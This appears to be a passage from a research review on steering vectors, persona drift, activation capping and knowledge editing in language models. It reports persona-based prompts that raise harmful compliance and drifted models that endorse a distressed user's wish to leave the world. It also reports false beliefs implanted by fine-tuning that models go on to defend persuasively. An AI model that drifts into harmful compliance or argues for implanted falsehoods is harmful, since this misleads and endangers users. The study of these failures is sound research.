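The classifier reads the hidden state after the model has received an answer, which is too late to influence that answer. The researchers therefore trained another classifier for steering, using the token just before the answer to predict whether the answer to a generic question would be Yes or No. They steered along this classifier's direction and asked the topic questions with no context and after the full conversation.

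With no context, steering made Yes more likely on both sets of questions. It still did after the consciousness conversation, but after the chakras conversation it made No more likely.

The test covered all four combinations of its two factors. The two effects on chakras questions have opposite signs, so changing the measurement scale cannot remove the interaction. An operator who had tuned the vector on short prompts would make the problem worse by increasing the vector's strength.

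The evidence is limited to two conversations and one model, and the paper doesn't report a control with random vectors. The vector also pushed the model towards answering Yes rather than towards the truth, so the result doesn't show an honesty vector making a model lie.

The main analysis doesn't explain the steering result either. Both conversations reversed the margin for true answers, but only one reversed the effect of steering. The two analyses use different directions at different tokens. A developer who saw the margin turn negative couldn't conclude that steering would have the opposite effect.

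### The assumption that fails

The additive formula assumes that steering strengthens or suppresses a belief "in an input-invariant manner", as Bigelow and colleagues put it. To fit the chakras conversation, the effect of one unit of steering, a, would have to be positive before the conversation and negative after it. Evidence from the context cannot change the sign of a, because the formula adds that evidence as a separate term.

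In the toy model from the start, the weights were w = (1, −1), and each unit of steering added 3 to the score gap. If a conversation changed the effective weights to (−1, 1), the same unit would subtract 3. A real model's final matrix is the same in every context, so the change must come from the layers between the steered layer and the output, which attend to the conversation and respond differently to different states.

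A context could also gradually rotate the relevant direction. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) measures the angle between the directions that separate true from false statements with and without a context, and reports consistent changes that depend on the layer. If the direction rotates by an angle θ and keeps its length, a fixed vector's effect along it is multiplied by cos θ, so the effect halves at 60°, disappears at 90° and reverses beyond that. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found mostly low cosine similarity between directions fitted without an instruction and those fitted when the prompt asked whether a statement was correct. Low similarity would make a vector weak, so these results better explain why steering fades than why it reverses.

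The chakras result doesn't show that the formula is wrong for the persona questions, only that its central assumption doesn't hold for every conversation.

### Other reasons a vector can backfire

Some vectors steer in the wrong direction from the start. *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* (2026) identified directions, across 15 pairs of models and concepts, that detected a concept well but reduced it when used for steering. Flipping the sign fixes such a vector, but it wouldn't fix the one in the chakras test, which worked as intended without context.

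Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis*, propose a mechanism that could depend on context. They built a vector for Gemma-3-4B by averaging the difference between hidden states for correct and wrong answers, then added it on questions about social bias and safety. Steering gave a larger boost to whichever answer the model already preferred, even when that answer was wrong. The researchers argue that such vectors capture which answer the model assigns a higher probability, and that this is usually the correct one.

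Steering would then strengthen the model's existing preference instead of shifting it. Suppose it multiplies the log-odds of the correct answer by 1.5. Log-odds of +2 would rise to +3, but log-odds of −2 would fall to −3. Any conversation that makes the model favor a wrong answer would therefore also cause steering to lower the log-odds of the correct one.

This explanation fits the chakras test poorly. The consciousness conversation also lowered the model's accuracy to well below half, yet steering kept its usual effect. And Lampinen and colleagues steered towards Yes, which was correct for only half of the questions. Yu and colleagues compared different questions without a preceding conversation, so the obvious next step is to test their vector on the same questions before and after a conversation that changes the model's preferred answer.

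### Playing a role or updating a belief

Lampinen and colleagues interpret their results as role-play, in which the model's representations fit the character it is playing at the moment while its knowledge stays the same. The swings during the argument support this interpretation, as does the finding that a transcript from another model has about the same effect as the model's own replies.

This reading overlaps with the belief-updating account of Bigelow and colleagues, since a model that infers which character is speaking is both updating a belief and taking on a role. But the argument between two copies rules out the simplest version of belief updating, in which the model keeps a single running total of the evidence. That total would stay near the middle when both sides argue equally well, and it wouldn't jump with each change of speaker. Separate totals for each speaker could produce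 the jumps. Berczi and colleagues proposed similarly separate beliefs for prompts with and without tags.

Neither belief updating nor role-play yet predicts the steering results. The additive form of belief updating rules out a reversal. Role-play allows one, because a direction could mean something different for each character, but it doesn't explain why the conversation about chakras caused a reversal and the one about consciousness did not.

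Experiments with personas suggest that a model can play a role without substantially changing what it represents as true. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) had Llama 3.3 70B play 15 historical characters, including Darwin, and applied a truth classifier to false claims each character would have believed. A system prompt made the model identify as the character every time, but the classifier rated the character's beliefs as only somewhat less false than other false claims on the same topics.

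Some kinds of training raised false claims further than others on a scale where 0 is the average false statement and 1 is the average true one. Ordinary fine-tuning on a character's answers raised the character's false beliefs by only 0.05, and a more intensive form of character training raised them by 0.12. Training that made the model broadly misaligned raised false claims about historical atrocities by 0.28.

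These results seem to conflict with the reversals in Gemma. The reason may be that Sturgeon and colleagues' prompts described a character or gave facts about its life, while the Gemma transcripts showed the model itself making the false claims over several turns. The models and classifiers also differed. Sturgeon and colleagues placed the statements in the user's turn instead of the model's, but this probably isn't the reason, since they got similar results when they moved them.

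It also matters whether the conversation erases the distinction between true and false or only moves it to another direction. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested this with single questions to models playing characters such as a flat-earther. The study placed true and false answers after the same persona prompt and measured how often a classifier scored a true answer above a false one. In Llama 3.3 70B, some earlier classifiers did worse than chance, including one at 33%. A new classifier, trained on data that included prompts demanding the wrong answer, much like the opposite-day prompt, reached 98%.

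So at least one direction can still separate true statements from false ones while the model plays a character who denies the truth. The classifier for Gemma was trained similarly and still reversed, but over a conversation instead of a single prompt. Running the classifier from von Klinski and colleagues on the chakras conversation would show whether it still separates true from false there. If it does, a vector along its direction would be a good candidate for steering whose effect doesn't reverse.

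### How readily long contexts change answers

The chakras conversation is an odd one, but ordinary tasks can change a model's positions as well. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, asked models a question, had them complete a task and then asked again. They also gave the models tasks in which choosing a tool or action implied a position, to see whether behaviour changed along with stated beliefs. These are the shares of answers and choices that changed:

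| Task | GPT-5, stated | GPT-5, behaviour | Claude 4 Sonnet, stated | Claude 4 Sonnet, behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 55% | 41% | 25% | 40% |
| Persuasion | 73% | 43% | 27% | 38% |
| Reading | 14% | 10% | 18% | 18% |
| Research | 2% | 10% | 11% | 15% |

The debates and persuasion lasted up to ten rounds and covered moral dilemmas and safety questions. The researchers looked for questions on which models disagreed, so the high figures don't apply to questions in general. The reading and research tasks used political questions, with readings of up to 80,000 words. Grok 4 changed 27% of its stated positions after reading, the most of the six models tested.

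Longer contexts didn't always produce larger changes. In the persuasion task, stated beliefs shifted in the first few rounds and then levelled off, while behaviour kept changing. Longer readings from conservative books generally produced larger shifts, but with progressive books the shift usually came early or not at all, perhaps because the models already leaned progressive.

The shifts also didn't depend simply on the most relevant passages. Blanking out up to 200 of the sentences closest in meaning to the question had no consistent effect, and giving the model only those sentences didn't reliably reproduce the shift. Geng and colleagues conclude that the overall framing matters more than particular facts, which makes it hard for an operator to filter out the text responsible.

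These studies measured only the models' responses and actions, and didn't steer the models. A changed answer may reflect an ordinary shift in log-odds, which would leave the effect of steering intact. Developers should still recheck a steering vector in contexts that change answers, especially if they tuned it on single questions.

### Edits that respond to the model's state

An edit could measure how the conversation has shifted the model's activations and act only when needed, instead of steering equally in every context. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) built such an edit for persona drift, their term for a model slipping out of its usual assistant character during a conversation.

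To compute the Assistant Axis, researchers had three open models with 27 to 70 billion parameters answer questions in 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and averaged the hidden states for each role. The axis is the model's average hidden state when it answers as its normal self, minus the average over the roles it fully adopted. The projection of a hidden state onto this axis measures how close the model is to its usual character.

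The researchers then ran 100 simulated conversations on each of four subjects, each up to 15 turns long, with another model playing the user. The models stayed near their usual character when helping with code and writing, but drifted from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. The user's latest message predicted much of the model's position on the axis (an R² of 0.53 to 0.77) but little of the change since the previous reply (0.10). The position therefore depends heavily on what the user has just asked, which fits the quick swings in the argument about consciousness.

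The further a role took the model from the assistant persona in one turn, the more often the model complied with a harmful request in the next, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. Drift isn't always harmful, though. The angel and demon roles are about equally far from the assistant persona, but the model gives more harmful answers as a demon.

To limit the drift, the researchers used activation capping:

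h ← h − v·min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here v is the Assistant Axis, scaled to length one, ⟨h, v⟩ is the projection of the hidden state h onto it, and τ is a threshold. If τ is 3 and the projection is 5, the minimum is zero and nothing changes. If the projection is 1, the formula adds 2v, which raises the projection to 3. The edit is therefore largest when the context has pushed the projection furthest below τ. A factorial test would find a large interaction between the edit and the context, which is what the method is meant to produce.

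Lu and colleagues set the threshold τ at the 25th percentile of projections from 912,000 responses. This is close to the normal assistant's average projection, so capping probably also makes small changes to many ordinary responses. They applied capping to 8 of Qwen 3 32B's 64 layers and 16 of Llama 3.3 70B's 80. On prompts that used a persona to elicit harmful answers, capping cut the rate of harmful responses by nearly 60% without lowering overall scores on four tests of ability. They chose the layers and threshold using these same measures, so the results may be slightly optimistic.

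The evidence from long conversations consists of case studies. In one, Llama gradually came to endorse a distressed user's wish to leave the world behind. In another, Qwen encouraged a user's belief that they were discovering a new kind of mind. When Lu and colleagues sent the same user messages again with capping on, Llama recognised the signs of distress and Qwen responded more cautiously.

In these replays, the capped model also wrote all of the earlier replies, so the conversation had drifted less by the time the dangerous messages arrived. The replays therefore don't show whether capping can correct a model that has already drifted. To test this, researchers could keep the original transcript and turn capping on only for the last reply.

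Such a test would also check whether the axis means the same thing throughout a conversation, as both capping and ordinary steering assume. If a conversation changed what the axis represents, the projection could look normal while the model behaved badly, or the correction could push the model in the wrong direction. The case studies show no sign of this, but neither did the consciousness conversation when Lampinen and colleagues tested steering.

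*PERSONA* (2026) adapts differently. Before each reply, it predicts how much to raise or lower each of five personality traits, skipping small adjustments. It chooses the sign of each vector's strength to match the personality that the conversation calls for, so it would still push the trait the wrong way if the conversation had reversed the vector's effect.

Operators can also correct drift through the context. *ContextEcho* (2026) measured drift in long coding sessions with 23 models from 10 organisations. Some models drifted substantially, even though coding had kept models stable in the 15-turn conversations, so the length of a session may matter as well as its subject. Condensing the earlier context didn't reliably reset them. Inserting an exchange of about 78 tokens largely restored the assistant's usual manner, whereas the model in the chakras conversation recovered only partly. But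 manner is easier to restore than accuracy, and a model that sounds normal may still give wrong answers it picked up earlier.

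## Edited facts when the context says otherwise

Conversations can lead a model to wrong answers, and they can also undo a change that developers deliberately made to its answers. Targeted edits are usually tested by prompting the model for the new fact with a single sentence and no other text. A high score on this test doesn't show whether the model will still give the new fact in a conversation, or whether the edit changes how the model treats information about other facts.

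### How earlier text can defeat an edit

Meng and colleagues edited a model to place the Space Needle in Paris by changing a weight matrix so that the subject's key retrieved a new value. Attention in later layers carries this value to the end of the sentence, where the model produces its answer.

Earlier text can interfere with an edited fact in two places. At the subject, it can change the key, so that the edited matrix returns less of the new value. At the end of the sentence, attention can pick up words associated with the old answer.

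Suppose an unedited model is asked where the Space Needle is and scores Seattle 5 points above Paris. An edit adds 8 points to Paris, putting it ahead by 3. A user then writes a sentence about Pike Place Market, a Seattle landmark, before asking the same question. The Space Needle's key now matches the edited one only 75% as well, so the edit adds 6 points instead of 8. Attention to the market's name also adds 2 points to Seattle, which now leads by 1.

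| Situation | Log-odds of Paris over Seattle | Probability of Paris |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited model, bare question | −5 | 0.7% |
| Edited model, bare question | +3 | 95% |
| Edited model, changed key only | +1 | 73% |
| Edited model, changed key and attention to the market | −1 | 27% |

The market's name would also add 2 points to Seattle in the unedited model, so that part of the loss is additive. The changed key reduces the edit's effect by 2 points, which is an interaction of −2.

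### Sentences related to the old answer

Park, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models*, built a benchmark called CHED to measure such losses. They started with 21,782 invented changes of fact, such as Michael Jordan playing soccer instead of basketball. They then searched Wikidata, a public database, for terms linked to the subject, the old answer or the new answer. They kept rare terms that were close in meaning, because common words distracted the models less. GPT-4o mini wrote a sentence of up to 20 words around each term. For example, a sentence about FIBA, the international basketball federation, could come before the statement about Jordan's sport. Other sentences named the subject, the old answer or the new answer directly.

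An edit counted as successful only if the model's next 50 tokens contained the new answer and not the old one. The table gives success rates for Llama-3-8B-Instruct after 1,000 edits with each method. The last column gives the average score on five tests of general ability, such as common-sense questions and coding.

| Editing method | No context | Term related to old answer | Old answer named | General ability |
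|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.3% | 0.9% | 0.4% | 49.9 |
| MEMIT | 90.9% | 72.7% | 46.4% | 47.1 |
| JEEP | 73.5% | 56.0% | 35.9% | 45.9 |
| PMET | 79.1% | 57.6% | 36.0% | 48.5 |
| EMMET | 94.2% | 90.5% | 78.0% | 7.4 |
| FT-M (fine-tuning) | 73.7% | 63.7% | 67.0% | 16.6 |
| CoRE | 92.4% | 83.1% | 55.4% | 47.6 |

EMMET and FT-M edits held up best when the context named the old answer, but both methods badly damaged the model. After editing with EMMET, the model answered fewer than 1% of the common-sense questions correctly, compared with 74.5% before. This damage may explain why the edits held up, since a model that can't use its context won't be swayed by an old answer there.

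The table includes the unedited model, so we can check whether MEMIT's losses are additive. Naming the old answer lowered the unedited model's log-odds of success by about 1.2. If the edit had kept its full effect, MEMIT would have succeeded about 75% of the time in that context, but it succeeded 46% of the time. When the context named a related term instead, the additive prediction was 87% and the actual rate was 73%. These estimates are rough because the unedited model rarely succeeded. The strict scoring may also exaggerate the loss, since it counts a model as failing if it gives the new answer and then mentions basketball in passing.

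The related terms themselves cause most of the drop in edit success. When Park and colleagues put only the term before the question, MEMIT's success rate was almost the same as with a full sentence. The rate also depended on where the text appeared. In a test that scored only the first 10 tokens, MEMIT succeeded 86.5% of the time when a sentence related to the old answer came as plain text and 73.9% when it came as a user's message. The researchers suspect that training models to please users makes user messages influence their output more.

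Their own method, CoRE, changes how MEMIT computes the new value. MEMIT averages over random openings that start with words like "The" or "Because", which have little to do with the fact. CoRE uses openings that contain the subject and the old and new answers, so the edit has to work in distracting contexts from the start. It also adds a penalty proportional to

Σ ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖²

where hᵢ and hⱼ are the hidden states that two different openings produce, and the sum runs over all pairs of openings and several layers. The penalty discourages an edit that depends on the opening. CoRE recovered more than half of MEMIT's loss with related terms, but much less when the context named the old answer. *SUIT* (2025) also reports better results than earlier methods on CHED. All of these contexts are very short, and none of them disputes the edit.

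Even without added context, measured success depends on how an edit is scored. Park and colleagues tested two other kinds of editing method, and each succeeded in at most 1% of cases under their strict rule. Tests that only compare the probabilities of the old and new answers can miss a model that starts with the new answer and then returns to the old one. *From Fact Overwriting to Knowledge Evolution* (2026) looks for a similar failure, in which a model states the new fact, then contradicts it and never returns to it. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) proposes asking the model whether the new fact is true or false, so that it can't pass just by producing the words it was edited to produce.

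### Prompts that raise doubt

In *SAKE*, Scialanga, Laugel and colleagues (2025) tested whether edits hold up when users openly disagree, using two prompts from *On the Robustness of Editing Large Language Models* (2024). Both prompts contain the new answer followed by an objection to it. In one, the user insists that the answer must be something else and asks the model to think again. The other names the old answer and includes an apology, as if the model had already conceded.

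The researchers compared four ways of changing a fact. ROME is the weight edit that Meng and colleagues used. ActAdd adds a steering vector built from a pair of prompts, one leading to the old answer and one to the new. The in-context edit puts "Imagine that" and the new fact before the question. Their own method, SAKE, replaces the hidden state h with

Ah + b

SAKE estimates the parameters A and b in its formula from the model's hidden states for about 100 paraphrases of the question, with and without instructions that made the model give the new answer. Ordinary steering moves the average of one group to the average of the other. SAKE's formula also matches how the states vary around that average.

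The table shows how often the models still gave the new answer, over 150 edits.

| Method | GPT2-XL, doubt | GPT2-XL, old answer named | Llama 2 7B, doubt | Llama 2 7B, old answer named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 33% | 14% | 1% | 23% |
| ActAdd | 82% | 81% | 83% | 98% |
| In-context edit | 4% | 3% | 0% | 4% |
| SAKE | 99% | 99% | 92% | 99% |

After ROME edits, both models gave the new answer to plain questions nearly 100% of the time. A nearly perfect score without context is therefore very weak evidence that an edit will hold up against a single objection.

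SAKE probably holds up because it changes the last hidden state, just before the model scores the possible next tokens, so no later layer can let the context counteract the change. However, SAKE makes this change only if it finds the prompt close enough to the paraphrases to concern the edited fact, and a long conversation might fail this check. ActAdd used the same check in these tests, so part of the advantage of both methods may come from recognising the question.

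The comparison also lacks an unedited model as a control. Both prompts contain the new answer, and Scialanga and colleagues note that the first often makes models repeat their input, so some of the successes could come from copying. *The Anatomy of an Edit* (2026) presents a later steering method for changing facts and uses the same two prompts, so the control would be useful there too.

Context may override weight edits so easily because the old fact is still in the model. Fine-tuning similarly left behind suppressed behaviours that examples could restore. *One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026) reports that switching off a small set of weights, chosen using a few edits, brought back original facts that other edits had replaced. *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* (2026) reports that editing the same fact a second time could make the model return to its original answer instead of giving the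 newest one.

### Facts that need their original context

An edit can also depend too much on context. In *Uncovering Context Reliance in Unstructured Knowledge Editing*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained 7- and 8-billion-parameter models on short texts that each contained several new facts, then asked about the facts one at a time. The models recalled facts from the end of a text much less accurately than facts from the beginning, scoring up to 56% lower on one measure of word overlap with the correct answer.

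The researchers suspected that the models had tied each fact to the text before it. For example, a model given text about Lionel Messi's birth and then his World Cup win might recall the win only after the sentence about his birth. To test this, they put the original preceding text before each question, after checking that it didn't contain the answer. The probability of the correct answer recovered almost completely, so the edits for these facts depended on having the right context.

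Zhou and colleagues prove that a single training step can produce this effect in a simplified transformer. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the model averages the scores from two words, the subject and a word from the surrounding text. The old answer scores 6 from the subject and 0 from the surrounding word, so it averages 3. Training on the whole text adds 4 points to each word's score for the new answer, which then averages 4 and wins. When a user asks about the subject alone, the old answer scores 6 and the new one scores 4, so the old answer wins.

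Two simple remedies failed. Splitting the text into separate sentences helped later facts slightly but harmed earlier ones, probably because words like "he" no longer referred to anyone. Training on paraphrases lowered accuracy throughout. The paper's method, COIN, adds a penalty when the model's prediction from the last few tokens differs from its prediction from the whole text. With COIN, word overlap still dropped from the first fact to the last, but by 22.9% instead of 41.8%.

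CoRE and COIN both train the model to give the same answer when the preceding text changes. CoRE does this to keep unhelpful text from blocking the new fact, and COIN does it so that the model can recall the fact without helpful text. An edit should pass tests with unhelpful text and tests without helpful text, since a method could do well on one kind and badly on the other.

### How deeply a model believes an implanted fact

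Slocum and colleagues tested how deeply models believe implanted facts. They call a belief deep if the model uses it in related tasks, holds to it under scrutiny, and represents it internally the way it represents genuine knowledge. They implanted 24 false facts of varying plausibility, using system prompts, fine-tuning on synthetic documents, or AlphaEdit, a targeted weight edit designed to protect other knowledge.

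The researchers tested whether the models used the facts by giving them tasks in which a fact mattered only indirectly. One false fact was that traders unconsciously set prices according to the Fibonacci sequence. When asked to improve a trading algorithm, the prompted and fine-tuned models both used this invented effect, but the model edited with AlphaEdit did not. The comparison puts targeted edits at a disadvantage, because the researchers had to break a detailed story into many separate subject-object links. Making more edits for each claim didn't consistently help.

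They then put the beliefs under pressure in three ways:

- A system prompt told the model that its training had included something false and asked it to reason from first principles.
- A user asked the model to find the errors in a text that assumed the false fact.
- Claude 4 Sonnet argued against the fact over four turns, pointing out contradictions.

Models often abandoned prompted beliefs, and targeted edits did poorly throughout. Document fine-tuning held up for most facts, including the false claim that Kansas voters passed an anti-abortion amendment in 2022. When told that it had learned something false, the fine-tuned model still answered that the amendment had passed, while the prompted and edited models correctly answered that voters had rejected it. In the debate, fine-tuned models often tried to persuade the other model with details from the invented documents.

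The scores may overstate this robustness. Another model classified each answer as matching the false or the true version, and the researchers discarded ambiguous answers. Evasive answers under pressure would therefore not have counted as a loss of the belief.

Longer reasoning made almost no difference. Slocum and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, on six of the false facts and had it reason for up to about 1,200 tokens, beyond which it mostly repeated itself. In one case, its reasoning mentioned that people commonly bake cakes at 350°F, but it still concluded with the implanted 450°F. Models switched between the false fact and the true one partway through their reasoning in at most 10% of cases. The researchers suggest that current training doesn't reward models for questioning their existing beliefs, so future reasoning models might behave differently.

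False claims that contradict basic knowledge, such as gravity following an inverse cube law, stayed fragile. A model could use this law to solve physics problems and still identify it as false when asked to criticise a text. Training worked better when the original model assigned a higher probability to the false answer.

In the internal tests, an ordinary truth classifier labelled most of the false facts as true after either prompting or fine-tuning, even though the model abandoned prompted beliefs when challenged. The researchers then trained a stricter classifier on a smaller model that had learned both true and false synthetic facts. This classifier detected the implanted falsehoods except for the most plausible ones, which all concerned recent events. The researchers caution that this doesn't prove the model disbelieved the falsehoods, because the classifier may have detected oddities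 of the synthetic documents.

A model might also be playing along without believing the fact. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) warns that role-play remains a concern after document fine-tuning. To check for this, Slocum and colleagues told an unmodified model to pretend that a false fact was true, then put it in situations where a wrong answer would cause harm. The unmodified model gave up moderately plausible false facts much more readily than the fine-tuned model, so the fine-tuned model was probably not just pretending.

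The researchers also combined fine-tuning with a system prompt that stated the same fact. The prompt slightly strengthened belief in some moderately plausible facts but significantly weakened belief in those that contradict basic knowledge. It may have drawn the model's attention to a claim it could recognise as false, though the experiment doesn't test this explanation.

*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) trained a model on synthetic documents with the relevant fact in the system prompt. The resulting prompted beliefs were stronger than those from prompting alone, but they still gave way to repeated objections more easily than beliefs from ordinary document fine-tuning.

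### Resisting false claims and ignoring true ones

A model does well in these tests if it keeps the edited fact. But the edited facts are false, so the user who objects is usually right. A developer who had updated a model about a change of prime minister would want it to disregard an old article naming the previous one, but to accept a reliable report that the new one had since resigned. The doubt prompts can't distinguish a model that does both from one that ignores all evidence.

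Suppose we give three edited models an anonymous rumour and then, in a separate conversation, an official record, both contradicting the edited fact. The table shows how much each source lowers the log-odds of that fact.

| Model | After a rumour | After an official record |
|---|---|---|
| Discriminating | 1 | 6 |
| Stubborn | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Credulous | 6 | 6 |

The stubborn model would rank first in a test that used only rumours. The difference between the two columns measures judgement better, and the stubborn and credulous models do equally poorly on it. Shapira and colleagues found a similar problem when their edit against sycophancy reduced the effect of useful corrections more than that of bad suggestions.

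An edited fact also doesn't need to withstand contradiction better than a fact the model learned in training. In *That's Deprecated!*, Bae, Churchwell and colleagues (2025) gave unedited Llama 3 models prompts that contradicted what they had learned. The models mostly kept their own answers about capital cities but adopted the prompt's answers about Olympic winners, which are probably rarer in training data. If a document overrides an edited fact about an obscure athlete, the edit may be no weaker than the model's unedited knowledge of similar facts.

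Slocum and colleagues fine-tuned a model to believe a false fact, then showed it a detailed account of the true facts from a simulated web search. Its belief in the false fact fell sharply. When they gave the unmodified model a search result describing the false version, it adopted the falsehood, for most types of fact, about as readily as the fine-tuned model had accepted the truth. The fine-tuned belief was thus no easier to overturn than real knowledge, but neither model was good at judging whether a search result was accurate.

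Search results changed beliefs more than claims from users did, and system prompts changed them least. Full accounts of the evidence also changed beliefs much more than arguments or requests to reconsider did. Developers who rely on an implanted fact can therefore expect an agent with web access to lose it, even if the model defends it well in a debate.

### Evidence about facts that nobody edited

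Even if every edited fact works as intended, the edits may change how the model treats evidence about facts that were not edited. Anand (2026), in *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, tested this by making 1,000 edits to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, then asking about 174 facts whose subjects did not appear in any edit. Before editing, the model had answered all of these questions correctly and confidently.

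Before each question, Anand placed a passage that agreed with the model's remembered answer, presented a different answer as a genuine update, stated it as a plain falsehood, or backed it with unsupported claims of authority. The measure was

log P(alternative answer) − log P(remembered answer)

with the question, the passage and both answers kept the same before and after editing.

The average change in this measure was misleading because large shifts in opposite directions cancelled out, so Anand looked at how much the values varied across facts. A narrower spread means the model responds more uniformly to passages about different facts. To see whether this matters in practice, Anand ranked the model's choices by confidence and plotted the error rate as the model answered more questions, starting with those it was most confident about. The area under this curve increases if the model becomes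 confident in wrong answers.

Several controls tested whether general damage to the model could explain the results. One ran the whole procedure without any edits. Others added random changes to the same layers, either matched in size to the edits or at five levels of severity. The table compares the controls with two editing methods, MEMIT and a cautious form of LoRA. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts ordinary text.

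| Change to the model | MMLU accuracy | Perplexity | Spread relative to original | Increase in error area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.8% | 9.8 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Random changes of matched size | 62.5% | 9.9 | 0.98 | 0.005 |
| Most severe random changes | 37.3% | 26.0 | – | 0.088 |
| Cautious LoRA | 62.8% | 29.0 | 0.64 | 0.107 |
| MEMIT | 60.5% | 11.5 | 0.62 | 0.102 |

MEMIT provides stronger evidence than LoRA, which Anand treats as the clearest case. MEMIT barely affected perplexity or accuracy, and random changes that did slightly more damage on both measures left the spread almost as wide as before. Anand favors LoRA because it left the MMLU score unchanged but increased the error area 20 times as much as matched random changes did. However, LoRA also tripled the model's perplexity, and random changes that raised perplexity almost as much did most of the same harm.

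After LoRA, the model's typical response to a false passage moved towards the remembered answer, whereas after MEMIT it moved towards the passage. Comparable random damage to the model produced most of the MEMIT shift. Both methods made the model worse at distinguishing passages it should follow from those it should not.

Another control tested whether the content of the edits mattered by training each edit towards the answer to a different fact. With 100 edits, this reproduced the narrower spread that Anand had found with a more aggressive version of LoRA, so Anand attributed that result to fine-tuning in general. With 1,000 edits, the control destroyed the model and was no longer a usable comparison.

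Anand then tested the models with document retrieval. For each question, the model received one correct document, one outdated one and one written to mislead. Accuracy fell from 59% before editing to 47% after LoRA and 45% after MEMIT. Real searches would rarely return such an even conflict, so the losses in ordinary use are probably smaller. The controlled measure predicted which models would do worse, but for MEMIT it barely beat chance at predicting which individual facts would fail.

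The size of the effect is uncertain in other models. In Mistral-7B, the increase in error area after LoRA ranged from 0.047 to 0.149 depending only on the order of the same 1,000 edits, though all of these values were far above the matched control.

Some common settings did much more obvious damage. Of the five combinations of model and editing method that Anand ran, three reduced MMLU accuracy to about chance after 1,000 edits. In all three, the usual tests still showed that every edit had succeeded and showed no unusual damage to unrelated facts.
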